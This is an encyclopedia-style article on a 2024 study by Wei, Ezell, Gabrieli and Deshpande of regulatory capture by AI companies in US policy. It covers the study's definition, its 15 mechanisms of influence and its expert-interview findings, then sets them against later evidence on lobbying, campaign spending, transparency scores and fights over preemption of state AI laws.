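# Chinmay Deshpande on regulatory capture by AI companies

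## Deshpande, the 2024 paper and its theory of regulatory capture

Chinmay Deshpande is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how institutions should direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Deshpande examined regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers results in policy that harms the public interest. They conducted 17 interviews with experts to learn which such outcomes AI companies might seek and through what channels the companies pursue them. They considered only general-purpose AI, meaning systems with a wide variety of uses rather than those built for a single domain.

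Accusations of capture were already common in debates about AI, but few people had explained how it would happen. The authors searched four databases for English-language articles that mentioned both AI policy and capture, found 255, and kept 120 that described some influence on policymakers. Most of the 120 discussed capture in only a few sentences, usually as a warning within a proposal about something else. The authors call this review limited and do not treat it as a measure of how mature the research is. They added a common vocabulary, made up of a definition, a classification of harmful outcomes, and a list of 15 mechanisms of influence. Researchers still draw on the paper, which is cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments sent to regulators by members of the public and organisations.

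### Authorship and versions

Deshpande was at Harvard University when the paper appeared, and later worked on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology policy and individual rights. Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND and also at Harvard Law School, organised the project and did most of the writing. Wei and Ezell conceived the study and collected the data. According to the acknowledgments, Gabrieli and Deshpande helped with data analysis, review and editing.

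After Wei had removed identifying details from the interview transcripts, Gabrieli and Deshpande each went through them independently and marked which policy goals, types of company and mechanisms of influence each expert had raised. Wei and Ezell had drafted the categories, and afterwards refined them and settled the few disagreements. Deshpande's contribution is therefore more visible in the paper's tallies than in its theory, though all four authors put their names to both.

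The paper has two versions. The shorter is a peer-reviewed, 17-page paper in the proceedings of the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The longer is a 39-page preprint that Wei and colleagues posted on arXiv on 16 October 2024. A law blogger had already quoted the preprint's executive summary on 25 September, in *Regulatory Capture* (2024). Anyone interested in the theory needs the preprint, because in the conference version Wei and colleagues name the mechanisms but refer readers to the preprint for the full definitions, the examples of harmful outcomes, the interview questions and the literature review. RAND funded the work with gifts from its supporters.

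### The two-part definition

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerts on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Policymakers here include legislatures, agencies, courts, White House offices and individual staff members.

Wei and colleagues adapted this definition from three scholars of regulation, Daniel Carpenter, Liam Wren-Lewis and Ernesto Dal Bó. They cite Dal Bó for the point that capture requires industry influence, and Wren-Lewis for the restriction that the influence must lead to regulation that unjustly puts private interests ahead of public ones. The word "unjustly" matters because nearly every regulation gives some weight to what compliance costs businesses, and it would make little sense to call all of it captured. Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research on capture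 gave a much wider definition, quoted in the law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Taken alone, that would count every successful piece of lobbying as capture, including lobbying that repairs a badly drafted rule.

### Strict rules and weak rules

Modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described an industry that welcomes regulation. If the government requires a licence to operate in a market, established firms can pay for it or already meet its conditions, but a newcomer may be unable to do either. The licence then keeps rivals out, so the established firms can charge more than they could under competition. In this classic model the harm comes from over-regulation, and the typical setting is a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve more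 cheaply than several.

Later scholars, including Carpenter, widened the model. An industry can also harm the public by securing weak rules or preventing rules altogether, and it can influence many parts of government besides the agency that supervises it. Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" to cover all of these models.

They observe that most commentators on AI still use "capture" to mean only Stigler's kind. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI safety. The name refers to the ban on alcohol sales, which preachers supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers supported because it was good for business. On this account, people sincerely worried about AI safety may end up helping large firms obtain rules that burden smaller ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the danger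 of capture as one argument against a central government regulator for AI. It adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI may threaten, might also capture such a regulator. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence from within the AI industry, though they acknowledge that other special interests shape policy too.

Under the narrow definition, capture can only mean excessive rules, so the remedy is always fewer rules, and a company that wants fewer rules can claim to oppose capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations for this reason. Their examples include the written evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong calls the tactic *reverse regulatory capture*. Under the wider definition, a company that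 defeats a useful safety law by lobbying could itself be accused of capture.

None of this refutes Stigler's worry. The 2024 paper still counts barriers to entry as a harmful outcome, and an accusation of capture can be true even if it is self-serving. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that make capture likely and that AI exhibits: fast innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and a concentration of resources in a few firms. It warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate may invite capture. But when officials depend on companies for expertise, the companies can talk them out of a good rule as easily as into a bad one.

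### What capture can produce

The authors sort captured outcomes, meaning the harmful results themselves, by where in the regulatory system they lie.

Some of the problems caused by regulatory capture lie in the content of policy. Rules may be too weak to protect the public, or so demanding that only established firms can meet them. Product standards may favor particular companies. A rule may also strike a poor balance between two values, such as safety and justice.

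Regulatory capture can also affect enforcement. Officials may fail to apply a sound law, exempt particular companies from it, or enforce it against only some firms.

The third place is the structure of the institutions that regulate. An agency may lack the money to write or enforce rules. An agency with two missions, such as promoting an industry and policing it, may carry out only one. The preprint's examples include both a lack of uniform rules, which lets companies shop around for the most lenient regime, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, when the federal policy is worse. Whether uniformity or its absence is a sign of capture therefore depends on how good the uniform rule is.

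### The 15 mechanisms

A mechanism of influence is a channel through which companies affect policy. Wei and colleagues put the 15 they identify into five groups.

| Group | Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy | Industry takes part directly in formal policymaking, to inform or persuade | Lobbying, private meetings, public hearings, court briefs |
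| | Procedural obstruction | Industry uses procedure to impede officials | A company files several lawsuits to stop an agency from enforcing a rule |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes | Industry gives money to campaigns, or personal gifts to officials and their staff | An agency employee receives free holidays |
| | Private threats | Industry threatens, openly or by implication, legal, reputational or other harm | Regulators decline to investigate because they expect the company to sue |
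| | Revolving door | Staff move between government and the industry it regulates | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting | Industry steers which problems, goals, measures and approaches policymakers consider | A company frames the question as how to regulate its customers or suppliers |
| | Information management | Industry selectively shares, withholds or distorts information that policymakers need | A company briefs officials on its product's benefits and omits the risks |
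| | Information overload | Industry sends officials more material than they can assess | Companies flood a public consultation with favourable comments |
| Cultural capture | Group identity | Officials lean towards people they see as their own group | A former executive, now a regulator, still identifies with the trade |
| | Relationship networks | Officials lean towards people they know | A regulator plays golf with trade association executives and picks up their views |
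| | Status | Officials lean towards people they look up to | A legislator wants to associate with the heads of a fashionable industry |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture | Industry influences researchers or think tanks, who then influence policymakers | A company funds a professor's research |
| | Private regulator capture | Industry influences private bodies with regulatory functions | An auditor grows close to a company, and its audits become ineffective |
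| | Public relations | Industry addresses the public, and so reaches policymakers | A company advertises against a proposed regulation |
| | Media capture | Industry influences journalists or what their outlets publish | A company pays for articles that support its policy position |

In the first four groups, the company or someone acting for it reaches the policymaker directly. Indirect capture requires that a company influence an intermediary, that the intermediary then influence policy, and that the policy harm the public. A research grant to a professor is only the first step. Wei and colleagues state this explicitly, which guards against the common mistake of treating evidence of industry money as evidence of capture.

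The authors concede that cultural capture is the least clear-cut group. They took its three mechanisms from the legal scholar James Kwak, who wrote about financial regulation. A company may create a social tie or simply profit from one that already existed, and in the second case it is hard to say exactly what the company did. The example for private threats raises a similar difficulty, because a regulator may expect a lawsuit that nobody has threatened.

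The mechanisms also overlap, so a single event can involve several of them. A former congressional aide's lobbying of old colleagues for a new employer is an example of both the revolving door and advocacy, and very probably of relationship networks too. The list draws on interviews as well as earlier scholarship. The authors credit procedural obstruction to one of their interviewees, and they revised the table between interviews as experts suggested new examples and mechanisms. They leave bribes and private threats out of their discussion of the United States because they consider them less relevant there.

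### When influence is not capture

The definition has two parts, influence and harm, so there are four possible combinations. To distinguish them, suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require AI developers to report serious accidents.

In the first version, developers persuade legislators to remove the reporting duty, and the public loses a protection it needed. This is capture because it involves both influence by the developers and harm to the public.

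In another version, developers point out that the bill's deadline is too short for anyone to work out what went wrong. The legislators extend it, and the reports become more useful, so industry's influence on the law has benefited the public. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this kind inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical expertise and information about what companies are doing.

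If instead no company does anything and the bill dies because the session ends, the public loses exactly as much as in the first version, and developers may be just as pleased. This is a policy failure but not capture, because the authors expressly exclude outcomes that arise without industry influence, even if industry benefits from them.

In the remaining combination, industry has no influence and there is no harm, as when the legislature passes a sound bill without industry's help. The paper also mentions a similar case, in which companies fight a good policy but fail to influence the outcome, so the public still gets it.

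The grid hides one complication. Developers might lobby hard against the bill, and the bill might then die because the session ended, as it would have without the lobbying. Influence and harm are both present, but the definition requires that the harm *result* from the influence. Establishing that requires knowing what would have happened if the companies had not lobbied. Much of the relevant conduct is private and hard to measure, which is why the authors interviewed experts.

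### The missing standard of public interest

The weakest part of the definition is its first half, the condition that a policy contravenes the public interest. Applying it requires an account of what the public interest is, and Wei and colleagues decline to give one. They write that the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict, and that deciding which outcomes are "properly" capture is beyond their scope. Their experts named 14 goals, including harm prevention, innovation, competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty.

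If the largest developers supported a licence requirement for training very powerful models and got it, someone who cares most about preventing accidents might see industry influence serving the public, while someone who cares most about competition would see an example of Stigler's model. The two could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture occurred. Outcomes that involve a poor balance between values are even more open to this kind of disagreement, because calling a balance poor presupposes a view about how much each value should count.

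The authors' choice not to rank public goals has some merit. Readers who rejected a ranking would have had a reason to reject the rest of the paper, and the list of mechanisms is useful to people of quite different politics. Under the framework, anyone alleging capture also has to say which public goal a policy sacrificed and what industry did to bring that about. And some outcomes count as harmful on almost any view, such as the catastrophic safety incidents, financial downturns and monopolies cited in the research the authors draw on.

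However, these agreed cases are least useful while legislators are still debating a bill, which is when people most want to know whether capture has occurred. A catastrophe may show in retrospect that the rules were too weak, but during the debate none has happened, and the dispute is largely about how likely one is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it. Wei and colleagues accordingly do not claim that industry has already captured US AI policy, or that it inevitably will. They also left beneficial industry influence out of their study, so their evidence can show which channels companies use, but not how often using them leaves the public worse off.

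## What the 17 expert interviews found

Wei held the 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so more than 17 people took part, but Wei and colleagues count interviews rather than people. The interviews were semi-structured, so Wei asked set questions and followed up where an answer called for it. Interviewees stayed anonymous so that they could speak more freely.

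### The interviewees and the questions

The 17 interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer. Five worked in academia or research, and six in US civil society, mostly at think tanks. Another three worked at think tanks in the European Union, and one was a policy expert at a British think tank. The authors found them through their employers, directories of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and deliberately invited people with different ideologies. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. This excluded the people with the most obvious reason to play down corporate influence, but it also means the study's account of companies' motives comes from outsiders.

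Wei first asked what goals AI regulation should serve, which kinds of company take part in policymaking, and what those companies want. Wei then showed interviewees a version of the table of mechanisms and asked what was missing and which mechanisms mattered most to AI policy. According to the preprint's interview script, Wei followed up on each mechanism they picked by asking whether companies already used it or were only likely to, whether the interviewee had personally seen it, and what examples they could give.

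Gabrieli and Deshpande coded the transcripts using categories that Wei and Ezell had developed from existing ideas rather than from what the experts said.

### The outcomes experts feared

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had. Most feared regulation that is too weak, or none at all. They described binding laws with weak requirements, exemptions for particular companies, and rules that apply to the businesses deploying AI models but not to the developers who build them. A researcher at an EU think tank pointed to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies had pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

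Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, which is the worry in Stigler's model of capture, and two of them doubted that it applied. An executive at a US think tank said that developers were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had not successfully commercialised their products. An economist at another think tank thought regulatory barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps most newcomers out. The executive's reason reflected the market in early 2024 and weakens as developers find paying customers. The economist's reason applies only to rivals at the frontier, and a costly licence could still burden a small firm that builds cheaper models.

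Enforcement came up less often, probably because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force. Grantmakers at a technology foundation recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. They said that officials who did not understand what was happening had let technology companies break old rules for as long as ten years. Each year of inaction, they said, made the lack of protection seem more normal. The economist thought AI companies might copy Uber, which disrupted local taxi regulation and left officials to legalise the result.

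No interviewee said that companies were then seeking capture through governance structures, the category that includes underfunded agencies and harmful preemption of state law.

### Why a company might support regulation

Companies sometimes ask for rules, and the interviewees disagreed about why. A policy analyst thought some companies sincerely wanted to put public health and safety first. A think-tank leader accepted that some support was genuine, but said more self-interested companies could co-opt it, by accident or on purpose. The foundation's grantmakers thought a large company may back a rule for political advantage when its competitors are doing something unpopular, for example with consumers' private data.

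The former congressional staffer gave the explanation closest to Stigler's. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids spending more on compliance while its competitors have to reach the same level. Under this explanation, the company doesn't have to want a strict rule, or even one that keeps anyone out of the market.

Any of these motives could lead a company to make the same public statement, so its support for regulation in general is poor evidence for any one of them. How it responds to a particular rule that would hurt its interests is more informative. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. That makes the sincere explanation harder to believe for those companies, but the others remain possible.

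### How companies exert influence

The tallies for ten of the 15 mechanisms are as follows.

| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

**Agenda-setting** includes giving policymakers reasons not to regulate AI at all and directing attention to some uses of AI and away from others. Interviewees had heard companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation are at odds. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images leaves policing, military and surveillance uses unexamined, and that developers deny responsibility when their models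 are used for those purposes. The same researcher objected that treating demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethical AI draws attention away from jobs and inequality.

A company can also influence regulation by setting its own standards first. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, and AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The think-tank executive said such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

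The former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which companies shift the argument to engineering detail. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which it knows far better and can produce at will. The British expert added that a technical framing can exclude groups that have a stake in the outcome. However, officials who ignore technical detail may write rules that do not work, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that technical discussion can improve regulation. The problem arises when that discussion replaces a decision about public goals instead of informing it.

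**Advocacy** includes dinners, private meetings and briefings. An expert at a technical research organisation said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The expert also considered an apparent industry consensus the biggest channel of influence, since governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create that appearance. The serving congressional staffer said that they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two of the EU interviewees said that larger members may have more control over an association's decisions. An official may therefore mistake the position of a few big firms for that of a whole industry. This involves both advocacy and agenda-setting, so the two highest tallies partly cover the same conduct.

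**Academic capture** rests largely on researchers' dependence on companies. Universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, so researchers collaborate with companies that have it, and the think-tank leader said that this favours research useful to those companies. The former congressional staffer observed that companies need not change anyone's mind, because they can support people whose sincere views already suit them. Other interviewees mentioned professorships, advisory boards and payments that free academics from teaching. At a conference on fairness in computing, the ethics researcher once asked a small circle of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a large percentage had. These examples are good evidence that industry reaches into research, but none shows research going on to shape a law or regulation,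 which indirect capture requires.

**Information management** depends on companies knowing things that officials do not. One interviewee noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about its language model GPT-4 than about earlier models, when developers normally released such data. Others mentioned secrecy about training data and companies' claims to have no information about their data suppliers' labour practices. The think-tank leader said that companies also publicise selected examples of responsible use, partly to suggest that officials have less need to intervene. A company may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so withholding information does not by itself show that it intends to influence policy, but it can still leave regulators unable to see what a rule needs to cover.

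Interviewees who raised **status** described both technical and social prestige. Some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and present the people who build AI as the only ones who understand it. Some politicians want to be close to a fashionable chief executive. Industry experts often know more. The former congressional staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They mixed helpful information with points that served the company, and an official without independent expertise would struggle to separate the two.

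The evidence on **media capture** was more mixed. Interviewees cited sponsored articles and events that companies co-host with news outlets, but both congressional interviewees said the press can be very hostile to technology companies.

The interviews provided little evidence for the rarer mechanisms. For donations, one interviewee cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. Many elected officials reportedly took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The only example of information overload was the large number of industry comments on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but there may have been many comments simply because many companies had something to say.

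### The revolving door: Mistral and Cédric O

Experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered. Some said it was pervasive in Congress, while the think-tank executive and the economist did not consider it a major issue at the time. An executive at a US advocacy group expected it to grow, as in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because most credible AI experts either have industry ties or would seek an industry job after leaving government. One interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had become a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

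Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O and the French AI company Mistral. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing, gives the dates. O advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 and was the minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023, 11 months after leaving office, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, which he advised on public affairs until February 2024. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) describes him as one of Mistral's major shareholders at its launch. According to Wei and colleagues, O had been known as a critic of the technology industry but then lobbied for an AI Act provision that would exempt Mistral from regulatory requirements.

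Some evidence suggests that this lobbying influenced the French government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says O played an outsized role in France's position on the Act. It also reports that Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state's highest authority make an announcement based on it the next. In December 2023, French senators criticised the government's position and the alleged influence of a lobbyist with conflicts of interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), which names O as the lobbyist.

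This is a clear example of both the revolving door and advocacy. Calling it capture also requires showing that the lobbying changed policy and left the public worse off. France had its own reasons to protect a promising national company and might have taken much the same position without O. Wei and colleagues say what O lobbied for, but not whether the final Act contained it or what harm followed.

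The harm is also open to dispute. At the 2026 hearing, O told deputies that regulation will always come too late, and that Europe cannot defend its values without companies able to rival the American ones. Anyone who accepts this could think lighter rules for Mistral serve the public. Someone more concerned with safety would reply that being French does not make a dangerous model safer. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law. That is a reason to doubt how much the lighter rules would have helped European independence, but it does not show that they would have been harmful.

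Whether O's move broke any ethics condition is a separate question from whether it led to a harmful law, since either could happen without the other. In February 2026 the deputy Philippe Latombe raised the case, without naming O, with Jean Maïa, the head of the French authority that vets officials' moves into private jobs. Latombe suggested that some of the authority's decisions might have seemed too permissive. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the authority forbids fewer than 10% of moves and allows 75% subject to precautions, and that this case raised the question of whether it could enforce those precautions.

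### How much weight the counts can bear

A tally shows how many interviews a mechanism came up in, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting came up in almost four times as many interviews as donations did, but a few large donations might matter more than many workshops. Some of the difference may come from where the interviewees work, since people at think tanks and universities see policy arguments and research funding directly but are less likely to see how a campaign donation affects a legislator. Wei asked whether interviewees had personally witnessed each mechanism, but the paper does not report how many had.

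Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Because Wei and colleagues revised the list between interviews, the tallies are not fully comparable. If they added procedural obstruction only after the interview that suggested it, everyone Wei interviewed earlier saw a list without it, and its count of one would be weak evidence of how common it is.

Even so, the interviewees added to what researchers had already written. Only one of the 120 articles in the literature review discussed status and none discussed media capture, yet each came up in seven of the 17 interviews. The list may have prompted some of those answers, but the interviewees supplied their own examples. This is a good reason to interview people as well as read articles, especially about influence that leaves little written trace.

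The authors acknowledge that their sample was small and not random. They reply that few professionals worked on AI regulation at the time, and that other interview studies with as few people or fewer have reached saturation, the point at which further interviews yield little new. This is a reasonable defence of the list of mechanisms but a weaker one of the ranking, because interviews can turn up every important idea and still misrepresent how common each one is among experts. The authors also cite other studies on saturation rather than showing that their own interviews had stopped producing new ideas.

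The paper gives no statistic for how often Gabrieli and Deshpande agreed in their coding, on the grounds that the coding was fairly easy and agreement was very high. That is plausible when the task is to note whether someone mentioned donations. It is less reassuring for agenda-setting and advocacy, because one anecdote can fit both and readers can't check the level of agreement without a figure.

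The authors also used targeted Google searches to find supporting news reports, research and other public material. These sources can confirm that a particular event took place, but they are weaker evidence of how typical it was, since someone searching for examples of influence will tend to find them.

The paper concerns US policy, but four of the 17 interviews were with experts at European or British think tanks, and Wei read aloud a definition of AI policy that was not limited to any country. Some of the most concrete examples, including Mistral and the attempts to narrow the AI Act, are European. The published tallies combine all 17 interviews, so readers cannot use them to work out a ranking for the United States alone.

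## What public records and later studies show

### Lobbying and campaign money

Interviews depend on what people noticed and remember, so Wei and colleagues also cited public records. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, had found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. One interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry, a figure Wei and colleagues trace to Corporate Europe Observatory.

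These figures show that companies had far more access than other groups. They are weaker evidence of how hard companies lobbied on AI, because a headcount counts a lobbyist who raised AI once in a year the same as one who worked only on AI. They also don't record what anyone asked for.

Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. That is a small sum for such a company, but private meetings cost very little.

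Campaign money grew much faster. Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 considered donations an important channel, though a fifth expert said they probably would become one. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic funded the other side of the debate in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards.

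Opponents of regulation did not get the result they wanted from the spending. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well. It also thought that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so neither side can claim much credit. Larger totals can also mislead. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) cite the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, but Musk also owns car, rocket and social media businesses, and nobody can say how much of the money concerned AI.

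### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues also tried to count how often different kinds of influence appear in published reports, which the interviews could not do. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They drew up a list of mechanisms from those discussions and earlier research, tested it on 25 articles, and then applied it to 75 more. The final list has 27 mechanisms in five categories.

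The 25 test articles were a random sample from 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw, then settled their differences by discussion. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

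Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Researchers interested in capture tend to collect articles about lobbyists, so the Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news coverage. But they are still a poor measure of how common lobbying is, because most of it never makes the news.

The readers also often disagreed at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Discussion can correct oversights, and Birhane and colleagues dropped labels on which the two readers could not agree, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might reach a noticeably different total. The 2024 interviews were easier to code because coders had to note what an interviewee said about influence, rather than decide whether a news event was an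 example of it.

Much of the new list matches the 2024 paper's, including lobbying, political contributions, the revolving door and research funding. The largest addition is "elusion of law", which covers companies that disregard existing law, interpret it in self-serving ways or move work to places with weaker rules. It was among the most common categories, mostly because of disputes over competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. Wei and colleagues reasonably have no such mechanism, because a developer that copies books without permission may be breaking the law but does not influence a policymaker by doing so. Such copying becomes relevant to capture if officials then decline to enforce the law or rewrite it to suit the company, as one interviewee feared when comparing AI companies to Uber.

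The list of 27 includes nothing like status or personal networks, which the interviewees raised. A reporter can easily document a lawsuit but is less likely to learn that a senator was flattered by a chief executive's attention.

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these activities. Almost half of the articles contained at least one, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16%) or is red tape (15%). One of the 27 mechanisms is government adopting industry's framing. An official who repeats one of these arguments may have learned it from a lobbyist or may have believed it for years, and a news report will rarely show which.

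The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they count different things. Birhane and colleagues count a mechanism wherever an article reports one, whether or not harm to the public followed, so their 249 instances are not 249 captured policies. They state that their results do not measure how much capture occurs or what the mechanisms cause. They nevertheless call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency and write of "government complicity", whereas Wei and colleagues caution against declaring that AI policy has already been captured. The stronger conclusion may be right, but it has to rest on the wider research Birhane and colleagues cite and on their view of what the industry is doing to public institutions, because the count alone cannot support it.

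### What companies tell regulators and the public

Public comments show more directly what companies say to officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 40 federal dockets, the files in which US agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. Its four authors narrowed 13,698 comments to 2,664, mainly by removing those shorter than two pages. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

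*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that, in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mostly on websites. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical literature, they would probably cite more of it. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

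The authors conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is fair, but counting citations tests only one version of the idea. A company can describe its own unpublished systems without citing anything, and an agency may have no way to check the description. The study also removed short comments, which makes it a poor test of whether the sheer number of comments can swamp officials.

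The authors also could not tell whether the comments changed anything, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule. They cite mixed evidence from other kinds of regulation. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, but Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. An agency may cite a company's objection mainly to show a court that it considered the point.

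The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some indication of what companies withhold, which is harder to study. Each year its researchers score major AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

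Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. Some companies also declined to submit a report, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. But scores also fell for most of the companies that were rated in both years. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. The clearest evidence is specific information that disappeared, such as the training compute and energy use that AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025.

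This supports the interviewees who complained about secrecy, but it does not show that anyone captured a regulator. The index measures what companies tell the public, and a company may tell an agency more in confidence.

### The fight over state laws

The interviewees had not seen companies seek capture through governance structures, such as preemption of state law. A year later, preemption was one of the main disputes in US AI policy. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support it. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

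President Trump returned to the issue with an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulations, but a president cannot repeal a state's law.

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot sensibly build one product to satisfy 50 legislatures, that small companies are least able to try, and that the effort would slow the United States in its competition with China. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking state laws would leave many harms unregulated. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to win the AI race, calling it the "Regulation Sacrifice",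 and argues that the security risks of AI are a reason for stronger rules.

A ten-year ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them would have been a much stronger candidate for capture than a national law about as strong as the state laws it replaced. But the ban failed, so it does not count as capture, however hard companies lobbied for it.

Companies had more success in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes, and the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a different law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The experts understandably did not anticipate any of this, since they were asked what companies were doing at the time,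 and companies have little need to press for preemption until states start passing laws they dislike.

### Who is capturing whom?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for the most advanced AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

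Part of the plan fits Stigler's model, since a large developer can afford assessments and testing more easily than a small one. The waiting period fits less well, because the developer with the strongest model loses the most from it. A critic could answer that leading companies lose little if they all slow down together. Axios noted that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

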